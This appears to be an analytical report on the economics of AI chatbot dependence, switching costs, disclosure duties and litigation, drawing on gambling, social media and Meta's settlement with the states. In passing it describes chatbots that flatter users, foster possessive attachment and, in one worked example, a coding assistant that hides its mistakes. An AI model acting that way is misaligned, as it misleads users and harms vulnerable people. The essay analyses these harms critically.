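Google's tool also lets users upload their exported chat history, in files of up to 5 GB, and continue old conversations in Gemini, according to Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The import can take up to a day. It is available only to adults with personal accounts, and Google may use the imported chats to train its models. The help page lists the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area as excluded, but PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK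 users* (2026) reported that a UK launch began on April 29.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which people keep their own data and let an AI agent of their choice use it. But it acknowledges that most users may be unwilling to download their data and pay for the computing.

The programmer can replace most of what she would miss by giving a new model a list of her projects and preferences. The lonely man can give a new model two years of chats, and it may imitate his companion fairly well, but he can't take the old model's way of replying with him because the company owns that model.

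### Companion chatbots and business systems

Moving a particular companion to another service is hard, even if users can easily find similar warmth there. Some users have tried to solve this problem themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers who saved their chats, maintained their companion's memory by hand or tried to rebuild it with other technology. One thought they had only hidden some conversations, then discovered that most of the older ones were gone.

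General assistants also serve as companions. Between 28% and 38% of each age group in Zou's survey used AI for companionship, so some ChatGPT users probably face the same losses as Replika users.

In business, the person using the chatbot often can't choose it. Among Microsoft Copilot users, 20% have a plan that an employer or school pays for, and only 8% pay for their own. An employee who dislikes the product has to persuade a manager to replace it, and the manager also has to consider contracts, staff training and connected databases.

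AI may make some parts of switching easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can increasingly handle migration work, such as matching the fields of one database to those of another and testing the connections. Only information that a firm can't export, or partners who refuse to move with it, would then keep the firm locked in. Many businesses also avoid relying on one supplier. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which most organizations were using several models at once.

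A firm that already uses models from two rival companies can shift work to the better model within hours. If one model keeps praising faulty code, its maker will probably lose business quickly.

### Why easy switching has two opposite effects

Easy switching punishes a company whose users notice a harm, because they can leave. It also punishes a company whose fix removes something that users want. Suppose that a share x of users would like to leave because of the harm, a share y would like to leave because of the fix, and only a fraction m of each group would find moving easy enough to do it. If annual revenue is V, and ignoring users who stay but spend less, the fix changes income by

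m × (x − y) × V

Making it easier to switch raises m, which increases a company's gain or loss from a fix but doesn't turn one into the other. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $100 million. The first sells a coding assistant that hides its mistakes, and 20% of its customers would like to leave over the mistakes and 2% over the fix. The second sells a companion app that flatters people, and 3% of its customers would like to leave over the flattery and 15% over the fix. If m rises from a quarter to a half, the first company's gain from a fix grows from $4.5 million to $9 million, while the second company's loss grows from $3 million to $6 million.

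In practice m probably differs between the two groups, and for companion apps the difference weakens the company's incentive to make the fix. Users notice a colder companion at once, but by the time they notice a harm that develops slowly, they have more to lose by switching.

Lock-in can help a well-meaning company keep its users when it fixes harmful behavior. If users would lose two years of shared history by leaving, the company can make its companion less clingy and still keep most of them. Klemperer's theory implies that the same lock-in lets a careless company neglect its users, so whether users benefit from being able to take their history elsewhere depends on which kind of company they are with.

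### Why rivals may not warn people about a hidden harm

A careful company may not profit from trying to win customers by telling people what a rival's chatbot does to them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, a 2006 paper by Gabaix and Laibson, explains why such warnings can be unprofitable, using the example of a hotel.

In an example from Gabaix and Laibson, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A second hotel could charge $100, include the extras and warn people about the first hotel. But a guest who hears the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing her own phone and taking a taxi. If that is $10 worth of trouble, her stay costs her the equivalent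 of $90, so she has no reason to pay $100 at the second hotel. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The first hotel's pricing survives only if enough guests fail to think ahead. If a share α of them do, extras bring in an average of 20α dollars a room, and competition lowers the price to 100 − 20α. An informed guest spends that amount plus $10 worth of trouble, which is less than $100 only if α is more than a half. In the general model, hiding the price of the extras can last when

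α > e / p

where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p is their price.

Hiding is harder to sustain when customers learn. Suppose guests have ten occasions to buy extras, and those who start out unaware become aware after five. The threshold in this example doubles to 100%, so the condition can no longer hold. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees.

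The theory fits a companion app that offers free chat and earns its money from attached users who buy extra messages. Someone who learns how the app makes money can keep chatting for free without buying anything, so they have little reason to pay an honest rival. Enough users are also uninformed for the theory to apply. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of people were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether those conversations were used to train their assistant.

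The hotel comparison fits less well when the harm isn't a payment. The $20 that a guest spends on extras goes to the hotel, which can then charge less for the room. When a chatbot user loses touch with his friends, the company gains only the revenue from his extra hours of chat, which may be far less than the friendships were worth to him. A careful rival could therefore offer him a better deal overall, and it has more reason than the honest hotel to tell him so.

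The lonely man also has to want that deal once he knows about it. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an informed guest spends $10 to avoid the extras and doesn't miss them, but the lonely man may know exactly what his AI companion is doing and still keep using it.

### When competition makes products more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that compete for people's time instead of their money. Each company chooses how addictive to make a free app. A more addictive app is worse to join, but once someone has joined, each extra minute is more tempting. People choose which apps to join and then divide a limited amount of time among them. A company earns more when people spend more time on its app.

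The functions behind the graphs in *Addictive Platforms* allow a small calculation. Spending time a on an app with addictiveness d is worth

1 − e^−(a − d)

to the user, and each unit of time costs her 0.5. Suppose she has 0.6 units of time to spend. If there is only one app, she gives it all her time even when d is zero, so the company has no reason to raise d. After subtracting the cost of her time, she gains about 0.15.

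With two apps, each company can take time from the other by making its app more tempting. Both raise d to about 0.07, the highest level she will accept before dropping one of them, and her gain falls to about 0.11. Each company still gets 0.3 units, the same as if neither had raised d.

When people have plenty of time, competition doesn't do this damage. A company without rivals makes its app more addictive until users are barely willing to join. Competing companies choose the same level of addictiveness or a lower one, because a user unhappy with one app can spend her time on another.

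How companies charge also affects how addictive they make their products. Ichihashi and Kim find that companies that earn only a flat fee choose zero addictiveness, no matter how many of them compete, because extra hours of use bring in no revenue. Users aren't always better off, though, since they now have to pay.

For chatbots, several of the assumptions look reasonable:

- Many people use more than one assistant. This is essential to the result, because if people could join only one app, competing companies would set addictiveness to zero.
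- The model leaves out network effects, meaning that an app becomes more valuable to each user as other people join. That omission is a drawback for studying Instagram, but it suits a companion chatbot.
- The lonely man already chats for four hours a night and has few hours left to give. A second companion app could grow only by taking time from the first, which is the situation in which competition does harm.

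The assumption about income is more doubtful, because computing costs make an hour of use taken from a rival worth less to a chatbot company than to a social network. The model also assumes that people can see how addictive an app is before they join. Someone who downloads a companion app out of curiosity probably can't, and then the risk that people will refuse to join does little to restrain the company.

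Ichihashi and Kim also find that if making an app more addictive is expensive enough, all the companies would earn more under a shared limit on addictiveness. Without that limit, a company that holds back loses users' time to its rivals. One clause of Meta's settlement with the states reflects the same concern, since it depends on what Meta's competitors do.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

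Social media companies can keep users because their friends are there, which most chatbot makers can't do. A student may dislike TikTok but stay because all her friends use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured the strength of this effect in a summer 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they asked how much the student would need if all the other participating students at the same university had also been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked whether students wanted all participants, themselves included, to deactivate. Students could ask for money to accept this or offer money to make it happen. Real payments depended on the answers, which gave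 students a reason to answer honestly.

| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others were leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the student would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. People who wished the app didn't exist most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. Students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone even more. Including them raised the average offer to $43, according to a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*.

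These figures come from people who were willing to consider leaving. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would also go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and students in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. But students who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so doubt probably lowered their offers.

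The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. On average, students wanted a substantial payment to agree to everyone losing access to the apps.

In a second experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more when everyone would leave TikTok under a proposed ban than when one person deactivated it alone.

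Most chatbots seem more like map apps than like TikTok, because users can leave without their friends leaving too. A lonely man who deletes his companion app doesn't lose touch with his friends, because they aren't on it. Being easy to leave should make a chatbot company more careful than a social network about harms that users notice.

A chatbot company can't count on users' friends to keep them from leaving after a fix. When Instagram hid other people's like counts, teenagers who missed them still had friends on the app, which gave them a reason to stay that people don't have when their AI companion becomes colder.

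A programmer whose colleagues all use AI might be afraid to stop on her own, even if she would be glad for the whole office to stop. Students who compete for grades might feel the same way. Researchers could test this by asking students how much they would pay for their whole class to lose ChatGPT for a month.

### When a refused user goes elsewhere

Suppose the lonely man's companion app stops acting out the possessive romance he is used to. He could stay and adjust to the change, move to an app from a less careful company, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. An attached user will switch if he values the old behavior more than the history he would leave behind.

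For the company, he is lost income wherever he goes. For him, the result depends on what he finds. Say that the old behavior did h units of harm a month, that the fix removes all of it for people who stay, and that a share k of users move to an app that does g units. The fix reduces the total harm as long as

k < h / g

If a rival app is equally harmful, the fix helps unless every user switches to it. If the rival is twice as harmful, the fix helps unless more than half switch. The argument against a fix that users will just go somewhere worse is therefore good only when a large share of them would switch or the rival is far worse.

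An open-weight model is an extreme case. Once it is on a user's computer, no company can filter, retrain or withdraw it, but no company earns anything by keeping the user up at night. Setting one up takes some skill and a reasonably good machine, though less than it used to. By November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, on his laptop.

There is some evidence that people move toward laxer products. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, the two most persistent complaints were content filtering and made-up facts, and Grok attracted users through its content policy. Five of the six people who had switched to Grok as their main tool came from ChatGPT. This is a tiny sample, and the survey didn't link the moves to any particular restriction.

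Other cases involve a real restriction but don't give a rate. The Reddit user whose compulsive habit began on Spicy Chat had gone there to escape Character.AI's filter, as opponents of filters would predict. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users tried to build their own versions of it, but they wanted the same companion back more than a laxer one. Character.AI's published figures don't show whether the teenagers it lost moved to other companion apps or stopped using them.

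Probably only a small share of ordinary users switch apps after a restriction, since few paying users seem to have kept choosing GPT-4o even when they could select it from a menu. The share is likely much larger among people who depend on the restricted behavior itself. Researchers could test this by following the same people across apps before and after a restriction and comparing them with similar users of an app that made no change.

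## What companies could be made to disclose

After a company restricts its chatbot, it can check its records to see which users left, what they had been paying and whether they came back. Outsiders usually learn such things only from a leak or a court case. Frances Haugen's documents revealed what hiding like counts cost Instagram, and the school districts' lawsuit revealed how many teenagers Meta expected to lose by making their accounts private. A law could require companies to publish facts like these, but this would change their incentives only if someone acted on the information.

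### Who would act on which facts

Investors would care most about how much revenue comes from dependent users, because a court or regulator could take that revenue away. In the worked example, dependent users supplied $100 million of a company's $290 million. An investor who saw a one-in-five chance each year of losing half of that $100 million would count it as an expected loss of $10 million a year and pay less for the shares. The lower share price would hurt managers who own shares, even before any regulator acted. But $10 million is less than half of the $25.1 million net loss from the fix, and another investor might see the $100 million as evidence of unusually loyal customers.

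Test results could be more useful to regulators and courts. Meta's staff had estimated both how many teenage users the company would lose with private accounts and how many unwanted interactions those accounts would prevent. Anyone who knows both estimates can judge whether it was reasonable for the company to wait, so publishing such estimates raises the legal loss L that a company risks by waiting.

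Users need facts about a chatbot's behavior that they can compare across products, ideally before they become attached. The lonely man is unlikely to leave his companion because of a statistic, but a parent choosing an app for a teenager or an employer choosing an assistant for its staff might well act on one. Disclosure to users therefore works mainly by influencing newcomers (R in the inequality) and much less by prompting existing users to leave (D).

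### Kindred's "Journey towards Zero"

The nearest precedent comes from Kindred, the online gambling company behind Unibet and 32Red. In February 2021 it began publishing quarterly figures for the share of its revenue that came from high-risk customers. It aimed to cut that share to zero by the end of 2023.

Kindred Group explained to a British parliamentary committee how it decided which customers were high-risk. Its software combined the customer's betting habits, details such as age and location, a score based on the psychiatric criteria for gambling disorder, and a financial score that drew on credit data. It then sorted customers into four bands, from no risk to high risk. The published figure included only revenue from the high-risk band.

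| Share of revenue from high-risk customers | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Kindred Group's chief executive, Henrik Tjärnström, admitted in the company's *Kindred’s revenue from harmful gambling 4.0 per cent in the fourth quarter* that the share of revenue from harmful gambling had been flat during 2021. The share then fell slowly, with a setback in the third quarter of 2022 (SBC News, *Kindred edging back towards sustainability target with 3.3% in Q4 2022*, 2023). At the average pace of those years, Kindred would have needed at least another decade to reach zero.

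Kindred could probably never have reached zero. It turned away about 7% of applicants on financial grounds, but its software identified high-risk customers largely by how they gambled, so most of them had already lost money by the time it flagged them.

The share was 3.1% at the deadline. Kindred Group reported the figure in *Kindred's Journey towards Zero numbers demonstrate sustainable long-term progress* without mentioning that it had missed its target. It had already dropped the date from its standard description of the goal by mid-2023. The trade publication SBC News did state plainly, in *Kindred suffers minor Q1 setbacks in ‘Journey towards Zero’* (2024), that Kindred had not reached zero.

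### What Kindred's figure could and could not show

In *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023*, Kindred Group corrected two of its figures upward, from 3.3% to 3.5% and from 3.0% to 3.3%. It attributed the error to how it handled data about customers who had barred themselves from gambling. Kindred deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it also said that it kept changing how it monitored harm and did not intend to restate older figures. Part of the decline in its figures may therefore come from changes in method.

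The share also moved when Kindred entered or left a country. When it stopped serving Dutch customers in late 2021, the reported share rose, according to SBC News (2022). Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero shows encouraging decline in high-risk revenue* (2025) acknowledges that the drop to 2.7% in late 2024 came partly from leaving markets without local regulation. The group average also concealed differences between countries. The British share fell from 5.5% to 4.6% during 2021, according to City AM's *Kindred Group lowers revenue from high-risk players ahead of government white paper*, while the share for the whole group barely changed.

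Kindred also published the proportion of flagged customers whose behavior improved after it intervened, which rose from 77% in early 2021 to 92% in late 2024. But the company flagged people when their gambling looked worst, and many of them would have gambled less afterward anyway. Without a similar group that it left alone, nobody can say how much of the improvement the interventions caused.

The company also used its figures in politics. In February 2023 it told the parliamentary committee that about 3% of its revenue came from high-risk players, and argued against blanket limits on stakes and blanket checks on what customers can afford. It also referred to "the 97% of customers that always gamble safely and responsibly". If it derived that number from the revenue figure, it wrongly treated a share of revenue as a share of customers and counted medium-risk players as safe.

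### What became of the practice

The French lottery company FDJ bought Kindred in autumn 2024 and renamed itself FDJ UNITED. Kindred was replacing its detection software at the time, according to Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero* (2024). The new software would have made later figures hard to compare with earlier ones even without the acquisition. The quarterly series appears to have ended with the February 2025 release.

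FDJ UNITED reported that high-risk players accounted for 3.0% of revenue at Kindred in 2024 and 1.0% at its own French online lottery, against a target of less than 2% for 2025. The lottery had already met that target in 2023, with 1.8%. In June 2025, FDJ UNITED (2025) promised to keep reducing the share and to announce new targets in early 2026. Its *2025 Integrated Report* (2026) lists seven financial and social goals for the coming years, and reducing revenue from high-risk players is the only one without a number attached.

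The measure also dropped out of executives' annual bonuses. FDJ UNITED's *2025 Remuneration Policy for Corporate Directors* (2025) instead tied a fifth of the target bonus to the number of online players the company had placed under a compulsory daily stake limit. The board reasonably wanted a measure that would not be affected when the company separated its lottery accounts from its betting accounts. But the number of players under a limit can rise because the company protects more people or because more people get into trouble. The same is true of the 33,000 calls to high-risk players that FDJ UNITED (2026) reported for 2025, up from nearly 20,000 the year before.

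Kindred's experiment had a modest result. The share fell by about a fifth in three years, but it is unclear how much of that fall the experiment caused, because regulators were tightening their rules in several of Kindred's markets and no competitor published a comparable series. Missing the target had no obvious consequences, and a new owner could stop publishing the series because no law required it.

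### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

AI companies have published less. The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many conversations showed signs of three kinds of trouble and how much a GPT-5 update improved the replies. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign of | Weekly users | People | Messages | Claimed fall in poor replies |
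|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% |

A weekly figure doesn't show how long users' signs of attachment last. If the same 1.2 million people show signs every week, the total for the year is also 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, the total is about 62 million, each showing signs for only one week. Many of these users are likely to be dependent only in the first case.

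These figures also don't show how much of ChatGPT's use comes from attached users. The 0.03% covers only the messages in which those users show signs of attachment. If they send ten times as many messages as other people, they account for about 1.5% of use. OpenAI hasn't said how much they pay.

OpenAI explains that detection is also difficult when the condition is rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are attached, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will flag about 0.22% of users, almost half of them wrongly.

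The claimed improvements compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, and OpenAI gave no starting rate. An 80% fall could mean that poor replies went from 50% to 10%, or from 5% to 1%. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Combining that with the later 65% fall would suggest a fall of about 74% from GPT-4o to the October model. But clinicians who compared those two models on difficult mental health conversations found a fall of 39%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different conversations and different judges, but readers can't combine them into a trend for the same reason.

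OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on that test rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between August and October. OpenAI built the test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the first score understates how well the model handled ordinary conversations. The GPT-5.1 system card, from November 2025, reported results for the same kind of test. Such scores measure how a model answers difficult prompts, and a company could improve them every few months without any fall in the number of dependent users.

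Anthropic has also published figures, but it counts conversations. It reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude sought emotional support, advice or company, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Since one attached user can have hundreds of conversations, these figures don't show whether Claude or ChatGPT has more dependent users.

In Georgetown Law (2025), three former officials of American consumer protection agencies asked why OpenAI had chosen these categories for its figures and left out others, such as substance abuse. They also asked whether OpenAI's clinical advisers had any influence when their advice conflicted with making money. They objected that OpenAI had not promised to update the figures regularly and had warned that future ones might not be comparable. Their earlier list of questions, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025),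 asked more about the companies' finances, including whether they had run A/B tests of flattering models to measure the effect on retention and paid subscriptions, and whether executives' pay depended on user growth or daily messages.

### Reporting duties in California, Washington and the European Union

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and its annual reporting requirement begins on July 1, 2027. Companies will have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. Referral counts are hard to interpret because a low count could mean either that few users were in distress or that the company failed to detect them. The law doesn't require companies to report figures on user dependence or revenue.

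On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The Commission used a power to study industries without bringing a case, so the answers are confidential, and it decides whether to publish a general report. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029.

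Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, though the lonely man already knows this. The makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but the public does not see those reports.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what would be useful. Each year, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess the risks they pose (including risks to mental well-being), pay for an independent audit, and publish the results. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. However, the full duties apply only after the European Commission designates a service.

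### What a useful report would contain

None of these duties covers the facts most relevant to a company's decision about a fix. A report that covered them would need three main items.

| Item | What the company would publish | How it could distort the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | Their share of users, hours and revenue | Narrow the definition, or close their accounts before the count |
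| Tests of fixes | The effect of each fix on use, revenue and harm, including fixes it rejected | Run fewer tests, or make them too small to detect anything |
| Time to fix | Days from the first evidence of a harm until a fix reaches most users | Avoid writing the evidence down |

For the first item, a company could survey a random sample of users about distress and failed attempts to stop, then match their answers to their use and payments. Meta did much of this with 20,000 Facebook users in 2018. A survey also avoids using software to label every user as dependent or not, which many people would resent. If 3% of users were dependent, a sample of that size would measure the rate with a margin of error of about 0.24 percentage points. If the rate were 0.15%, the sample would include only about 30 dependent users, too few to estimate their spending reliably, so the company behind a general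 assistant such as ChatGPT would have to survey more of its heaviest users and adjust the results for that.

Companies seldom publish the second item, even for fixes they adopt. OpenAI did so in part for its safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. It said that users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. Other companies can infer that a similar fix would probably do little harm to their business. The leaked results of Project Daisy, which include a margin of error for each measure, are a better model for such a report. Companies could reasonably ask to delay publication by a year so that competitors don't learn their plans.

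The third item depends heavily on when counting starts. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o about two days after it noticed a problem. The same response took at least four weeks if counted from the strange emails its leaders received in March 2025. Instagram launched private accounts for all teenagers nearly five years after the researchers recommended them. A sensible rule would count from the earliest internal document or outside complaint that describes the harm.

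The definition of dependence matters just as much when a company reports its share of dependent users. A hypothetical companion app has a million users and earns $5 million a month. Ten thousand users feel distressed without the app and have tried and failed to quit, and they pay $60 a month each. Another 40,000 meet only one of these conditions and pay $25 a month each. If dependence requires both conditions, dependent users make up 1% of all users and supply 12% of revenue. If either condition is enough, they make up 5% of users and supply 32% of revenue.

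Suppose the company uses the broad definition in the first year and the strict one in the second, while its reliance on these users grows. In the second year, they supply 36% of revenue by the broad definition and 14% by the strict one. The company can then report a fall from 32% to 14%, although the share rose by either definition. A company that changes its definition should therefore publish figures under both definitions for at least one year. Neither Kindred nor OpenAI has promised to do this.

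### Whether disclosure works

Warnings to users have a poor record. British gambling companies used to put the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in their advertisements. Philip Newall and colleagues tested it in randomized experiments, published in 2022, and found no reliable sign that people who saw it bet less. Warnings can also make things worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A company that has warned users about its AI's flattery may likewise feel freer to leave the flattery unfixed.

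Simple grades that people see when they choose look more promising, though the evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the case in 2019 and attributed the apparent fall mostly to an earlier salmonella outbreak.

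Published figures can also lead companies to change whom they serve. When New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients, surgeons operated more on healthier people, and sicker patients did worse, according to a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues. A chatbot company could similarly lower its reported share of dependent users by closing their accounts. Those users would abruptly lose their companion, and some would move to an app that publishes no such figures.

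The most serious objection is that companies may stop looking for harm if they have to publish what they find. Meta ended Project Mercury after unfavorable early results even though it had no duty to publish them, and a duty to publish would have given it a reason not to start. A law therefore has to require companies to measure harm as well as report it, and it has to specify the method. SB 243 takes a small step in this direction by requiring companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

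Outside audits can make the figures more accurate, depending on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a system in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

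Under the Digital Services Act, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. Meta's settlement with the states also provides for an auditor. An auditor of dependence figures would need access to the raw survey answers and payment records, since nobody could have found Kindred's error about self-excluded customers from its press releases. Accurate readings gave the Gujarat factories a reason to clean up because the regulator that received them could fine a plant or shut it down.

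## What legal liability and design rules change

The chatbot maker in the worked example would lose a net $25.1 million a year by fixing a behavior that its dependent users want. The law can change that result by raising L, the legal loss from doing nothing. It can also require the fix, or bind rivals as well. Binding rivals lowers U, the income lost through the fix, because users who dislike the change can't get the old behavior from another company.

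Requiring rivals to make the same fix can make a lawsuit much more effective. Suppose two-thirds of the $33.8 million in lost income comes from users who would move to a rival. If every rival had to make the fix and those users stayed, the lost income, U, would fall to $11.3 million and the net loss to about $2.6 million. If the fix removed a 5% yearly chance of a court award, an award of about $51 million would be enough to justify it, compared with about $502 million if rivals could still offer the old behavior.

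### The Los Angeles verdict and the New Mexico judgments

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products in ways that harmed a young woman's mental health, and awarded her $6 million. *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) reports that Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. Meta is appealing, and Google said it would too.

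Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over product design, and state governments have done the same. Thousands of similar claims are pending. If Meta lost 3,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion, though some plaintiffs will lose and appeals courts may reduce or overturn some awards.

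New Mexico sued Meta for endangering children and misleading consumers. The state has won more than $900 million, which Meta is challenging. Most of that comes from an August order requiring Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

A much larger New Mexico judgment, in October 2026, ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion over the data firm Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' information, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That is about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives as $201 billion. The case had nothing to do with dependence, but it shows how large penalties under a state's consumer protection law can become, and states have relied on the same kind of law in their suits over addictive design.

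### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into the trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. In June the judge had refused to dismiss the states' claims because the evidence on deception and harmful design was in dispute. No court has ruled on whether those claims were right.

Teenagers under 18 in the participating states get new limits on Instagram and Facebook. Some of these limits become stricter if Meta's main rivals accept similar duties.

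| Term | Now | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app, two hours in all |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments | About $12 billion | About $5 billion more |

*Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the stricter hours. Only a parent can lift the two-hour limit, and opening a second account doesn't extend it. Meta also has to hide like counts by default, block cosmetic surgery filters, mute most notifications during school hours and offer a feed that isn't personalized. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set accuracy.

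These terms include hidden like counts and a ban on the filters, two fixes described earlier that Meta had declined to make the default. The daily limit, like Norway's loss limits for gamblers, reduces income only from the heaviest users.

Sources disagree about whether the settlement limits infinite scroll, the design that keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. Rossini lists it among the features that the settlement curbs. But Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, cite Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who says the settlement doesn't address it. Both descriptions have some basis. The feed can still go on forever, but Meta must make teenagers pause after 15 minutes of continuous use of its apps, and twice more within the first hour and a half. The Alabama Attorney General says these pauses are meant to "interrupt endless scrolling".

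Reports of the settlement amount differ mainly because they count different agreements. The settlement with the 47 states is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, which explains the $18 billion in some headlines (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*). Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, puts the guaranteed amount at $12.1 billion. Rossini puts it at $12.7 billion, with another $5.3 billion that depends on rivals. Rossini's figures total $18 billion, so they probably include Texas.

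Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the settlement on the day Meta announced it, after questioning lawyers about the details, although Rossini and JURIST both described it as awaiting her approval.

### What the settlement costs Meta

Spread over ten years, $12.1 billion comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, and $17.1 billion to about 0.85%. In the Project Daisy test, hiding like counts cost about 1% of revenue from the users affected. The annual payment is therefore about as burdensome as a single moderately expensive fix.

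Meta owes the guaranteed money whatever it does next, so the payment gives it no reason to make another fix. The payment affects future decisions mainly by showing Meta and other companies what a lawsuit can cost. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and Meta removed most of that risk by settling for a small fraction of that amount. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

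The required changes matter more because Meta no longer controls several decisions. A growth team that forecasts a loss of teenage users can no longer delay the night block, since a court can enforce it. But Meta still decides how to build each feature, and an employee whose bonus depends on usage may prefer a version that teenagers can easily get around.

An independent auditor is supposed to catch this. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general jointly choose the auditor, who can inspect raw data and internal documents that aren't legally privileged. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a research group, worries that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST says there will be public summaries, so parents may learn the auditor's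 conclusions without seeing the figures behind them.

The audits last five years and check whether Meta has kept its promises. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, wants an outsider to measure how much harm young people experience. Without such a measure, Meta could comply fully with a time limit that teenagers avoid by borrowing an older cousin's account.

### Whether rivals have joined

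Meta argued in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that limits work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The argument is self-interested, but the browser experiment gives it some support, since people who saw fewer toxic posts spent more time on other sites. Ichihashi and Kim's model also implies that companies can all earn more under a shared limit than if each had to limit itself alone.

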